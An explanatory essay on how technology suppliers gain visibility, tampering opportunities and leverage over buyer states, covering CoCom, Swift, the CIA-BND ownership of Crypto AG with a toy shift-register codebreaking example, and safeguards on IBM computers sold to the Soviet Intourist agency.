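# Technology supply as a source of intelligence and leverage over rival states

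## What can a supplier learn about a country that buys from it?

Countries buy much of their technology from abroad, sometimes from rivals. The supplier learns what the buyer ordered, where the goods went, and sometimes what the buyer does with them. The supplier's government may use that knowledge, or may use the trade itself as a threat. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) sets out a widely discussed theory of how states do this. The older practical question behind it is whether to sell to a rival at all.

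A government practises denial when it refuses to let its companies sell a technology to a rival. The rationale is that a rival that has to invent or steal the technology will probably get it later and in smaller numbers. The longest attempt was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan agreed, without a treaty, which goods not to sell to communist states from 1949 to 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison of CoCom with today's controls on China, recounts that the members met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of "dual-use" technologies (those with both civilian and military applications), such as computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. It is hard to say whether this worked. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978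 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Shortly afterwards, the CIA revealed that weak enforcement had let the Soviets put integrated circuits to military use faster than expected.

Refusing to sell a technology to a rival slows the rival down but also makes its progress harder to track. A country that cannot buy the technology has a strong reason to work towards self-reliance, the ability to meet its needs from domestic producers, and its former suppliers then lose the information they gained from selling to it. How much that loss matters depends on how much a supplier could learn from the trade, which varies a good deal with what it sells.

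Supplier access is whatever a supplier, or its government, can learn about a buyer or do to it because the supplier provides the buyer's technology. One part is visibility, which is information about what the buyer bought, where it is and how the buyer uses it. A second is the chance to tamper. Someone who handles the goods before the buyer does can secretly alter them so that they leak information or fail, as the CIA and West German intelligence did with the cipher machines of the Swiss firm Crypto AG. The third is leverage, the ability to change a buyer's behaviour by threatening to withhold supply, which depends on how much a cutoff would harm the buyer.

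A supplier may have leverage over a buyer without learning much about it, or the reverse. The only maker of a sealed component may have great leverage but learn almost nothing about its buyers, while a company that hosts a foreign ministry's email learns a great deal even if the ministry could switch hosts within weeks. Pursuing intelligence can also undermine leverage, and vice versa. Tampering works for as long as the buyer trusts the goods, and a supplier that carries out its threat to stop selling also stops learning about the buyer.

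### Channels of visibility

A supplier's first source of information is the paperwork for a sale. A buyer has to tell the seller what it wants and how much, and if the seller's government requires an export licence, the buyer usually has to disclose much more. The clearest current example is China's control of rare earths, a group of metals used in electric motors, jet engines and missile guidance. Since April 2025, exporters have needed a licence from China's Ministry of Commerce to ship seven of these metals. The Chinese exporter files the application, but according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), which advises European buyers, the foreign customer has to provide the end-use declarations and technical specifications, and the ministry wants details it can verify. German carmakers had to provide a letter with each batch of rare-earth magnets promising that they would not be put to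 military use.

*China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026) concludes that Beijing is gaining unprecedented insight into Western dependencies, while Western companies lack a full view of their own supply chains. Sanderson inferred this from the information the ministry requests, without doing fieldwork in China or interviewing Chinese officials, and it is less clear how the ministry uses that information. The export licences also give Beijing leverage. Magnet exports fell sharply in April and May 2025, before the ministry began to grant licences, and several manufacturers abroad suspended production lines.

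A supplier that delivers goods learns where they go. Farrell and Newman cite the historian Harold James on Britain in the decades before the First World War, when the City of London was the centre of the world's trade finance and insurance. Insurers had to know the ship, the cargo and the port, and James argues that this business gave British military planners a unique insight into where strategic goods were moving and how to interrupt them. If a supplier's technicians assemble a large machine on the buyer's floor, they can also see the size of the hall, the power supply and whatever stands next to the machine.

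Suppliers return to make repairs and deliver spare parts, sometimes for years. TechRadar's *The CIA’s most ridiculous Cold War spy weapon was a Xerox photocopier* retells the story of Ray Zoppoth, an engineer who helped create the Xerox 914 copier. By Zoppoth's account, a small team at Xerox found a way to hide a home-movie camera inside the machine, aimed at the mirror that reflected each document onto the copying drum. A light sensor triggered the camera whenever the copier lit up. The CIA then trained the regular repairman of the Soviet embassy in Washington, who installed the camera in 1963 and was to collect the film on later visits. The evidence is thin. One colleague confirmed the story but would not go on the record, and the CIA has neither confirmed nor denied it. Still, the method is plausible, and it needed nothing unusual except a machine that broke down often and a repairman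 the guards knew.

A supplier can learn about a buyer through ordinary maintenance, without covert surveillance. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that in 2025 the Trump administration negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict Tokyo Electron and ASML staff from servicing the companies' chipmaking machines in Chinese plants. The aim was to deny China full use of the machines, which are complex and run badly without service. But the restrictions would also keep the engineers from seeing inside the plants.

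A software supplier may not need to visit a country to learn about it. When a phone checks for an update, it reveals to its maker at least that it is switched on, which software version it runs and its network address. Many products also send back records of crashes and use. Farrell and Newman describe mobile phones as "active sensors". Updates also let the maker change a product it sold years earlier. A cautious buyer can prevent most of this by keeping the product off the internet, but must then install updates by hand or do without them.

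That option disappears with hosted services, because a cloud company stores its customers' files and runs their programs on its own computers. Under PRISM, a surveillance programme of the American National Security Agency (NSA), the US government could compel technology companies to hand over records about non-Americans. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said of the traffic passing through American firms, "This is a home game for us." China had kept many of those firms out and built up its own, so the US could always learn less this way about China than about Europe.

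### Hubs, and the case of Swift

Farrell and Newman start by asking why a few companies end up in the middle of so much of the world's business. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. A node's degree is the number of ties it has. In a standard model of growth called "preferential attachment", a newcomer links to an existing node *i* with probability *k*ᵢ / Σ*k*ⱼ, which is that node's degree divided by the sum of all the degrees. A bank with a hundred partners is then ten times as likely to attract the next one as a bank with ten, so early leads grow. Hubs also form because many services become more useful as more people use them, and because well-connected nodes receive more information, which makes them better partners. Once a hub exists, a challenger with a better product still has to persuade many users to move at roughly the same time.

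Companies build hubs for efficiency and profit, and states later use them in two ways. In what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, a state with access to a hub can collect the information that passes through it, including information about dealings between third countries. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. In the chokepoint effect, the state bars an adversary from using the hub or penalises it for doing so. In terms of supplier access, the first effect is visibility and the second is leverage. Tampering plays little part in the theory.

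Under the theory, a state must meet two conditions to exploit a hub. It must have legal or physical control over the hub, and it must have institutions able to use that control, such as an agency with the power to demand records or order a disconnection. The internet shows why the second condition matters. The United States had the hubs and an agency, the NSA, that could collect data from them, so it got the full panopticon effect. But it had no comparable institution for ordering technology companies to cut other countries off, and successive administrations thought an open internet served American interests anyway. A large market does not make up for failing to meet these conditions. China and Japan also have big markets, Newman told The Wilson Quarterly in *Panopticons and Chokepoints* (2020), but in many areas they lack the leverage over global networks that the United States has.

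The United States and Europe could do both in international payments. Swift, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is a cooperative of banks near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks but does not move the money. European banks and American competitors of First National City Bank (later Citibank) founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that First National City was developing. It began operating in 1977 with roughly 500 firms in 22 countries. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

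Swift's records were valuable because payment messages include the names, addresses and account numbers of senders and receivers (Elsea and Murphy, *Treasury's Terrorist Finance Program's Access to Information*, 2006). An international body against money laundering asked for access in 1992, but Swift refused, comparing itself to a telephone operator. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records. Swift could not easily resist, because it kept a copy at a data centre in Virginia, where American law applied. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Fact Sheet* (2019) credits the programme with thousands of valuable leads. That is the Treasury's own assessment, but the European Commission also judged the programme important and efficient. The terms limited searches to terrorism, so the Americans could legally use much less than the records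 contained.

The intelligence also depended on secrecy. When newspapers exposed the programme in June 2006, the U.S. Treasury Department called the disclosure a grave loss because the programme's value had come from terrorists not knowing it existed. From the beginning of 2010, according to Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*, messages between European countries stayed in Swift's European centres, out of reach of an American subpoena. The United States now needed European consent to keep receiving data stored there, and it negotiated an agreement with the European Union that took effect in August 2010.

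Swift became a chokepoint for Iran in 2012. Nineteen Iranian banks and another twenty-five institutions had been using it in 2010. In February 2012 a US Senate committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on Swift itself, and on 15 March the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) prohibited supplying financial messaging services to listed Iranian entities. Swift (2012), bound by Belgian law, announced the same day that it would disconnect the sanctioned banks two days later. Reconnecting them became one of Iran's main aims in the nuclear negotiations, and the 2015 agreement provided for it.

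Farrell and Newman offer the two cases as a "plausibility probe", and two networks that both have the United States near their centre cannot show how common such power is. They also say little about how the chokepoint and panopticon effects interact. A bank that can no longer send messages through Swift leaves no new records there, so cutting it off also reduces the information that can be collected.

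### Goods that leave the supplier's hands

Most technology trade is more like selling a lathe than running Swift. Farrell and Newman say that not every market is a network in their sense. Oil, for instance, comes from many sellers, and no single point controls it. Depending on one foreign maker for a particular good is a real weakness, but they treat the power this gives the supplier as an older and separate kind, which works between two countries and doesn't let the supplier see anyone else's dealings.

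A supplier may learn less from a product it sells than from a hub it runs, because the product may never send data back. The supplier knows about the order and perhaps the delivery address, but this information goes out of date if the buyer moves the machine, resells it or puts it to another use. A sales ban also works more slowly than cutting off access to a hub. Disconnection from Swift took effect within days, whereas a ban on selling machine tools leaves the buyer with the tools it already has, and the pressure builds as those wear out or become outdated.

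A company may also know things about a buyer that its own government does not. In the 1980s American analysts noticed that Soviet submarines had more advanced propellers than any the Soviet Union had produced before. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an investigation then found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets advanced milling machinery in breach of CoCom's rules. The companies had known about the sale all along but had strong reasons not to disclose it. A government gets intelligence from a supplier when the company chooses to share what it knows, or when the law requires it to and someone checks that it complies.

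Artificial intelligence is supplied both as sold goods, such as advanced chips shipped to a Chinese data centre, and as hosted services, such as the same chips kept in a cloud company's building and rented out over a network. Very few firms make the best chips. Fishman, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint, and he counts AI chips as a chokepoint because Nvidia, an American company, has more than 85 per cent of the market.

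China is working to replace those imports. According to Farrell and Newman, an American ban on sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, appears to have made Beijing seriously reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Huawei, a larger Chinese company that Washington also cut off, recovered by developing its own technology and widening its range of products. Farrell and Newman expect states that are less integrated into the world economy to be less exposed to information gathering, and they expect those states' exposure to chokepoints to depend on how self-sufficient they have become. When a Chinese buyer replaces an American chip with a Chinese one, American records contain one less order and delivery, and the next cutoff would do somewhat less damage to China.

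## How did the CIA and West German intelligence profit from selling cipher machines?

During the Cold War, most governments encrypted their diplomatic and military messages by machine, and more than 120 countries bought machines from Crypto AG, a firm in the Swiss canton of Zug. From 1970, the CIA and the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the firm. They made money on the sales, but they mainly wanted the messages, so they weakened the machines to let American and German codebreakers read what customers sent.

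Crypto AG is the best-documented large case of tampered goods. Most of the evidence comes from two internal histories by the agencies that ran the operation: a 96-page account that the CIA's historians finished in 2004 and an oral history that German intelligence officials compiled in 2008. Journalists obtained both and published their findings in February 2020, but they have released only excerpts of the histories. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries* reprints the Washington Post's investigation. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, by two Dutch collectors who advised the journalists, covers more of the technical side. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation (GPDel) also obtained the CIA history. According to its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the document is authentic, but some of its details about Switzerland are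 wrong.

### From withholding good machines to selling weak ones

Boris Hagelin, a Russian-born Swedish engineer, made his fortune in the Second World War, when the US Army had about 140,000 cipher machines built to his design. He later moved his business to Switzerland, where Crypto AG opened in 1952. Most countries then used Hagelin equipment, and American codebreakers could read the messages it encrypted. His new model, the CX-52, had wheels that moved irregularly, which defeated all their existing methods. William Friedman, the leading American cryptologist and a friend of Hagelin's since the 1930s, warned his superiors that they would be unable to read these countries' messages within a few years.

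Friedman proposed paying Hagelin to keep the good machines from most of the world. His superiors turned the plan down in 1950 and again in 1951 because they did not trust Hagelin, but Hagelin behaved as if they had accepted. He told the Americans who his customers were, and in 1952 he sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to examine. Under an unwritten understanding, countries the United States approved of could buy Hagelin's best models, and the others would get older, weaker ones. The Daily Herald dates this understanding to a dinner in Washington in 1951, while *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, gives 1953.

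The Americans secretly worked through Hagelin's private company to keep CX-52 cipher machines from certain countries, with imperfect success. The NSA, which took over American codebreaking in 1952, would not give Hagelin a list of countries to refuse because, according to Crypto Museum, the list would have revealed its targets. Meanwhile, unsold CX-52s piled up, and in 1957 Hagelin covertly sold 347 of them to countries the Americans had wanted to exclude.

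In November 1960 the CIA wrote the arrangement into a licensing agreement. Hagelin could sell anything to NATO members, Switzerland and Sweden, and a chart set out what everyone else could buy. In return he received $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year, according to Crypto Museum. He also persuaded Brazil to exchange machines that were unbreakable in principle for a model the NSA could read.

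Selling a country a weak cipher machine that looks good can stop it from seeking a better one, whereas a country that is refused a good machine may buy one from another firm or build its own. The chance to sell such machines came in the mid-1960s, when electronics began to replace gears. Crypto AG's engineers had almost no experience of electronics, so the NSA designed the encryption for the firm's first electronic model, the H-460. The CIA history describes this as a change from a "denial operation" to "active measures". The agencies had been paying Hagelin not to sell, but from 1963 the CIA also paid him $10,000 a year to seek orders in countries where the NSA wanted to see machines whose messages it could read, even if the sales might be unprofitable for the firm.

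In 1967, when Hagelin was in his seventies, French and German intelligence offered to buy him out, and he told the CIA. After two years of hesitation, the CIA and the BND bought his firm, Crypto AG, in equal shares in June 1970 and excluded the French. They paid 25 million Swiss francs, which Crypto Museum converts to about $7 million and the Daily Herald to about $5.75 million. The lower figure fits the exchange rate of the time better. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the new owners by using bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper. The German company Siemens advised Crypto AG in exchange for 5 per cent of its sales, and would have posed as the owner if anyone had asked.

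The firm's sales rose from 15 million francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975. The BND kept the accounts and handed the CIA its share of the profits in cash, in an underground car park. Both agencies spent the money on other operations. The firm stopped being profitable in the late 1980s. The CIA bought the BND's half for about $17 million in a deal that closed in 1994, and by then the firm would have failed without American subsidies. In 2018, the CIA sold the remaining assets for $50 million to $70 million, by officials' estimates. Nobody has published full accounts, so it is unclear whether the operation made money overall.

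### How to weaken a cipher machine

Machines of this kind produce a keystream, a long series of numbers that looks random, and add it to the message one letter or bit at a time. A second machine with the same settings produces the same keystream and removes it. An eavesdropper who can predict the keystream can read the message. A repeating keystream also helps the eavesdropper, because two stretches of the message then have the same numbers added to them. Subtracting one stretch from the other cancels the keystream and leaves the difference between two pieces of ordinary language, from which a codebreaker can often recover both.

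Some settings on the CX-52 produced a keystream that soon began to repeat. An untrained user could easily choose such a setting, which is why, according to Crypto Museum, the US Army and NATO never adopted the machine. Security therefore depended on the instructions as well as the mechanism. In the 1960s the CIA and the NSA agreed to rewrite the manuals so that different customers would get different ideas of how to use the machines securely. A customer misled in this way could take the machine apart and find nothing wrong with it. Customers also received different models, marked with small letters whose meaning only Hagelin and the NSA knew. In Crypto Museum's *CX-52 collection*, the Argentine foreign office's machine is a CX-52a, and the Dutch and Swiss ones are CX-52c.

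In 1965, Peter Jenks, an NSA mathematician, altered the CX-52 so that it always produced a long cycle. This removed a known flaw, but he also made the movement of the wheels predictable enough for the NSA to attack. Crypto AG advertised the result, the CX-52M, as the more secure version, and customers ordered it in large numbers.

Jenks then applied the idea to electronics. The basic part was the shift register, a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each bit moves along one cell, and the bit at the end drops out and becomes part of the keystream. The circuit then fills the empty cell with the sum of certain other cells, modulo 2 (so 1 + 1 = 0).

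A toy version with four cells shows both how such a circuit works and how it fails. Let each new bit follow the rule

a(n+4) = a(n+1) + a(n), modulo 2

and let the register start with 1, 0, 0, 0. The output is

1 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1

after which it starts again from the beginning. Four cells can hold sixteen patterns, and the all-zero pattern produces nothing but zeros, so a cycle of 15 bits is the longest possible. It has eight ones and seven zeros in no obvious order, and a simple test for randomness would find little wrong with it.

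Now suppose that a codebreaker can guess eight bits of the message, perhaps because an embassy begins every telegram with the same address. If those bits are 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 and the intercepted ones are 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0, adding the two modulo 2 gives the first eight bits of the keystream, 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 1. The codebreaker knows that there are four cells but not which of them feed the sum, and so writes the rule with four unknowns, each either 0 or 1:

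a(n+4) = c₀a(n) + c₁a(n+1) + c₂a(n+2) + c₃a(n+3)

Each of the last four keystream bits has to equal the sum that the rule makes from the four bits before it:

| Keystream bit | Four bits before it | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th: 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 = c₀ | c₀ = 1 |
| 6th: 0 | 0 0 0 1 | 0 = c₃ | c₃ = 0 |
| 7th: 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 = c₂ | c₂ = 0 |
| 8th: 1 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 = c₁ | c₁ = 1 |

The codebreaker now has the rule, and the first four keystream bits are the register's starting contents. Together these let the codebreaker generate the rest of the keystream and decrypt the rest of the message. A longer register makes the cycle much longer but the attack only slightly harder. With 40 cells, the cycle can exceed a trillion bits, yet 80 known keystream bits are enough to break the cipher.

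Real machines combined several registers in ways that simple equations like these do not describe. *Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020), a study of European codebreaking based partly on Dutch intelligence sources, reports that codebreakers commonly used "correlation attacks" on them. Suppose a machine has three registers and outputs whichever bit at least two of them produce. The output will match any one register about three-quarters of the time. A codebreaker can try every starting pattern for that register alone, keep the one that matches about 75 per cent of the output, and then do the same for the other two. With 20 cells in each register, this takes about three million trials, compared with a billion billion to test all three at once. Academic researchers did not publish the method until the late 1980s, so before then a customer's own mathematicians could have checked a machine carefully and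 missed the flaw.

Jacobs also describes a rigged machine from the Dutch electronics company Philips, for which the codebreaking arithmetic is public. Philips weakened the machine with help from the Dutch navy's codebreakers. Breaking a message meant solving up to 2²⁴ (about 17 million) sets of 150 equations in about 110 unknowns, like those in the table. General-purpose computers of the time could not do this, so Philips designed a special chip. The chip needed 150 steps for each set and ran at a million steps a second, so breaking a message would take at most 42 minutes.

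Jenks planned for Crypto AG's own electronic machines to use a circuit that seemed to produce endless random characters but repeated itself often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, infers that the early machines had shortened keystreams, and adds that the obvious method in more modern ones would be to reduce the number of keys the machine really uses. The machines did not send out their keys, with one known exception, a voice encryptor that hid its key at the start of each transmission. The NSA still had to intercept the messages, mostly by radio, and then do the computing, but the weakened encryption shortened the computing, at times from months to seconds.

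### How much more the NSA could read

The CIA history puts numbers on the gain. In 1977 the NSA was reading about 57 per cent of the cipher messages it intercepted, and the historian estimated that without Crypto AG the figure would have been 29 per cent or less. Around 1980 the share depended heavily on the machine:

| Machine | Share of intercepted traffic the NSA could read, around 1980 |
|---|---|
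| Older mechanical Hagelin machines | 82% |
| CX-52 | 50% |
| Crypto AG's electronic machines | 96% |
| New machines from Gretag, a Swiss rival | about 7% |

Messages from customers who kept their old mechanical machines would have stayed readable whoever owned Crypto AG. The purchase mattered when customers replaced those machines, because they bought models whose traffic the NSA could read almost completely instead of something like Gretag's. The size of the gain depends on what they would have bought otherwise, and the CIA's estimate may be generous. According to Crypto Museum, Western agencies also had influence over most other makers, including Siemens and Philips. When Egypt left Crypto AG, it went to the Austrian firm Mils Electronic, which the BND controlled, although some of Mils's machines were probably secure. Even if the estimate is somewhat too high, the difference between 96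 and 7 per cent is very large.

The intelligence reached the top of the American government during several crises. In 1978 the NSA read President Anwar Sadat's messages to Cairo while he negotiated with Israel at Camp David. After militants in Tehran took 52 Americans hostage the following year, President Carter often called the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, to ask how Iran's leaders were reacting to the latest proposals. Inman told the journalists that the agency could answer about 85 per cent of the time, because Iran and Algeria, the go-between, both used Crypto AG machines. In some periods, roughly 40 per cent of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded came from the machines.

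A sale did not guarantee intelligence. Nigeria bought a large shipment of machines, but after two years no intelligence had arrived. The company sent someone to find out why, and they found the machines in a warehouse, still in their packaging.

Some of the successes credited to the operation are also doubtful. After a bomb in a West Berlin discotheque killed two American soldiers and a Turkish woman in 1986, President Reagan described messages between Tripoli and Libya's embassy in East Berlin, and the Daily Herald treats this as a near exposure of Crypto AG. But Jacobs's Dutch sources never saw Libyan traffic from the firm's machines, only from Gretag's. They had not intercepted these messages, so they could not rule out that Libya sent them on a Crypto AG machine. Jacobs suspects that the histories, written mostly by people who did not work on the codebreaking, credit the operation with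 too much. Whichever machine Libya used, Reagan's speech shows the difficulty of acting on such intelligence, because Iran knew that Libya was a Crypto AG customer and became more suspicious of its own equipment.

### The Falklands War

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, in April 1982. Its navy and diplomats used two Crypto AG models, the HC-550 and HC-570. According to Jacobs, Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had neglected Argentina and could not read their messages. The Dutch could, because the BND had shared the details of the rigged algorithm through Maximator, a secret alliance of Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. A Dutch source who was directly involved told Jacobs that a specialist travelled to GCHQ and explained how the machines worked, but left the British to work out how to break the messages.

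Accounts conflict on whether the Americans helped Britain decrypt messages. Crypto Museum says the NSA refused to help, whereas a BND officer wrote that the British naturally got their methods from the Americans. According to the CIA history, the Reagan administration passed intelligence to London, which is different from passing on the means to decrypt. Jacobs suggests that Britain asked both the Americans and the Europeans for help and that the Dutch answered first, perhaps while Washington was still deciding whether to take sides.

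It is also hard to say how much the codebreaking mattered. The CIA's historian called it critical to Britain's success, and a BND author suggested that it may even have decided the war. Both were writing about their own agency's achievement, and the published excerpts do not show which messages changed which British decisions. Argentina found out during the war that someone was reading its traffic, possibly because the MP Ted Rowlands had said so in the House of Commons on 3 April. It could not replace its machines in time, so it began changing its keys every hour instead of every three days. This was sensible, since an hour's traffic might be too little text for an attack to work.

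After the war the Argentines demanded an explanation. Crypto AG sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor who worked for the firm and, secretly, for its owners. He told the Argentines that the NSA had probably broken an outdated voice scrambler but that their main Crypto AG machines were unbreakable, and they kept buying from the firm.

### Why the secret held

Argentina had found a weakness in the firm's machines once before. In February 1979 Jürg Spörndli, a Crypto AG engineer who did not know who owned the company, discovered that 100 characters of known text were enough to break the HC-500 series, which Argentina later used in the war. The company had sold more than 1,700 of these machines. The NSA hurriedly designed replacement chips, but in June the Argentine navy found the same weakness and summoned the chief executive, Heinz Wagner, to Buenos Aires. The Argentines accepted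 his offer of the new chips and wanted a promise that the firm would not warn their neighbours, whose messages they hoped to read by the same method.

Other complaints were handled in much the same way. Italy and Egypt found fault with the H-460 in 1976, and Egypt complained about another model in 1978. Each time, the customer received an improved algorithm that was harder to break, but the NSA could still read the messages with more computing power. Customers could confirm that the flaw they had found was fixed, but they could not easily find others.

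Crypto AG's own engineers were a greater danger, because most of them were trying to make good machines. Spörndli wrote a fix for the Egyptians that the NSA could not have broken, but management replaced it with the NSA's. When the Syrians complained, the head of research, Peter Frutiger, gave them a secure algorithm, and the NSA suddenly could no longer read Syrian traffic. Wagner fired Frutiger in March 1977. This infuriated the Americans, who thought a resentful former employee was more dangerous than a disobedient one. Frutiger said in 2020 that he had known about the operation, had cooperated with it and had left for reasons of conscience. In 1978 Wagner hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom the NSA considered "too bright to remain unwitting". Caflisch designed an algorithm that the NSA expected to be unable to break. The factory had built it into 50 machines before management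 stopped production, and the company sold those machines to banks.

The owners decided they needed an expert on the inside and recruited Widman in 1979. He met NSA and German codebreakers every six weeks and brought their designs back to Zug, where his reputation discouraged argument. According to the BND history, a rigged algorithm now had to be undetectable by the usual statistical tests and, if someone did find the flaw, easy to pass off as a mistake.

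The Americans had worried about Frutiger, and in 1977 he told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned Crypto AG and weakened the machines it exported. The police asked the army's signals office to check, and the office recommended obtaining a suspect machine from abroad, which according to the GPDel took until 1982. A year later the office reported that it could neither prove nor disprove tampering, although the circuits did not quite match the user documentation. Most of Crypto AG's customers had little chance of settling the question, since Switzerland had failed to do so even with its own specialists and the company's former head of research as an informant.

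The most serious crisis came in March 1992, when Iran arrested Hans Buehler, one of the company's best salesmen, who knew nothing of the operation. He spent nine months in prison before Iran released him for $1 million, which the BND secretly paid. Buehler suspected that Iran knew more about his employer than he did, and after the company dismissed him he took his suspicions to the press and Swiss television. The Swiss police questioned him again, along with 20 other current and former employees and board members, but could not establish who owned the firm. At least half a dozen countries, including Argentina, Egypt, Italy and Saudi Arabia, cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost at once.

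Suspicious customers had few good alternatives, which may help explain Iran's decision. A replacement might be no safer, and the owners ran smear campaigns against Gretag, the main secure rival. They could sometimes block a switch altogether. When Chile threatened to move to Datotek, an American maker, Widman replied that Datotek would never get an export licence, knowing that the NSA would make sure of it. Bribes helped win over some officials, and many poorer countries never got round to replacing machines that still worked. Customers may also have reassured one another. Andreas Linde, the Swedish businessman who bought Crypto AG's international business in 2018, said he had dismissed the rumours partly because so many governments were still customers and, he assumed, had tested the machines thoroughly.

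### The allies, the Swiss and the countries that did not buy

Under the original agreement, all NATO members, as well as Sweden and Switzerland, could buy secure machines. The Americans kept shortening the list, and by the late 1980s their targets included the NATO allies Belgium, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain and Turkey. The BND objected to selling weak machines to allies, and the two owners could not agree over Turkey. The Americans bypassed the Germans by asking Philips to make a rigged machine for Turkish diplomats. The BND had shared the algorithms with its European partners, so they too could read the targeted allies' messages. Jacobs notes that this left Belgium's Crypto AG traffic open to two separate groups of countries.

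A reunited Germany inside the European Union stood to lose a great deal if its neighbours learned of the operation, which seemed likely after Buehler's arrest. The BND left in 1993. The CIA maintained that it went on sharing the results, but a BND officer recalled that the Americans changed some of the algorithms and that only Swedish help kept the Germans able to read the messages. Dobson and colleagues also point to the danger to the company's staff, many of whom travelled to client countries to sell or repair rigged machines without knowing the risk.

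The GPDel found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known the truth about Crypto AG since autumn 1993. The service collected details of the weak algorithms so that it could read foreign messages itself, and later did so with American consent. The delegation judged this lawful but held the Swiss authorities jointly responsible for what Crypto AG did, and criticised the service for not informing successive defence ministers. One member, Philippe Bauer, told Swissinfo that the eavesdropping had helped Switzerland, especially when Libya was holding Swiss hostages.

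The delegation assumed that Crypto AG had never sold weak machines to Switzerland itself, and attributed this partly to Swiss officials' ability to inspect the machines and even influence their design. Such access is possible only when the maker develops and builds the machines domestically. The delegation concluded that the Swiss government could not responsibly buy encryption from foreign suppliers. Other governments have since come to distrust much other foreign equipment in the same way. The successor company did not survive the exposure. The Swiss authorities suspended its general export licence, and in July 2020, according to Crypto Museum's *Crypto AG*, it announced that it would lay off 83 of its 85 employees.

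The operation was already declining by then. From the late 1980s, more governments developed their own encryption, and Iraq largely stopped buying because Saddam Hussein insisted on domestic machines. Later, strong encryption became available in ordinary software that anyone could afford.

The main limit from the beginning was that the Soviet Union and China, the two countries whose communications the United States most wanted to read, never bought from Crypto AG. They suspected its Western ties and used their own systems, which American codebreakers in the early 1950s found almost impossible to break. In 1988 the Swiss authorities noticed that the intelligence services of Soviet allies in the Warsaw Pact were trying to obtain some of the machines through intermediaries, though it is not clear whether they meant to use them or study them. The CIA's historian claimed that the Americans still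 learned a good deal about the Soviet Union and China from what other governments wrote about their dealings with them.

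## Could the West trade computers for a view inside the Soviet Union?

The Soviet Union would not buy Western cipher machines, but in the 1970s it was eager to buy Western computers, because its own were years behind. American officials worried that a computer bought to book hotel rooms could also do calculations for weapons designers, which nobody could detect from outside the building. The United States therefore approved some sales only with safeguards, meaning conditions such as inspections and usage logs that were meant to show how the buyer used the computer. Unlike Crypto AG's customers, who had no idea who was reading their messages, the Soviets knew about these conditions when they agreed to the sales.

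### The Intourist computers

In 1975 a task force from five US agencies, led by Maurice Mountain of the Pentagon, studied IBM's plan to sell a reservation system to Intourist, the Soviet state travel agency. Intourist arranged travel for foreigners in the Soviet Union and for Soviet citizens abroad, and it wanted a system that could handle 11 million travellers by 1978. Robert Ellsworth, an assistant secretary of defense, forwarded the task force's report and expressed serious doubts about the sale in his covering letter, *Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth* (1975).

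IBM proposed to install two linked System/370 computers at the agency, one to take bookings and the other to produce reports and serve as a backup. Officials measured a computer's power by its processing data rate, in millions of bits per second. The smaller machine, a 370/145, had a rate of 14.8, and the larger, a 370/158, had a rate of 43, above CoCom's normal limit of 32. IBM expected to replace the smaller machine with a second 370/158 as the work grew. The system was the largest American computer system yet proposed for a communist country.

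A booking system has to respond quickly at the busiest times, so it has spare capacity for much of the day. The two computers could also work separately, so Intourist could have taken bookings on the smaller one and used the larger one for other work at least half the time.

The task force first looked for a way to limit what the processors could do. One option was to disable floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers and is needed for weapons design but not for hotel bookings. IBM estimated that this would cost about $50,000. But the processor loaded its floating-point instructions from a small disc that came with every machine in the series, so the Soviets could have restored them with a copy of the disc and a slight change to the wiring. IBM would also have had to adapt its later updates for this one customer. Slowing the larger computer to the speed of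 the smaller one would have required reworking the software, at a cost of about $3 million. The task force concluded that no feasible change to the processors could prevent misuse.

The disk drives were easier to limit. IBM's plan included 48 drives that were two generations ahead of any American officials knew the Soviets were making. The drives suited military databases, and someone could easily move them to another computer. The task force recommended that IBM supply 24, and more only if Intourist showed it needed them.

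For everything else the task force relied on people and paperwork. IBM's Western staff would work at the site until the larger computer had been running for at least three years and Intourist was using the system for its own functions at least 75 per cent of the time. They could enter at any time and examine the documentation of every program. IBM's operating system would record how the computers were used, and Intourist could not modify it without IBM's permission. Every month Intourist would send the US embassy in Moscow a report, countersigned by IBM, showing how much of each computer's time went to maintenance, software development and Intourist's work, and how long it was idle. IBM would control the spare parts and take back any major assembly that it replaced. After the resident staff left, IBM would still visit every month. If the Soviets broke the terms, Washington could make IBM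 withdraw its people and stop all support.

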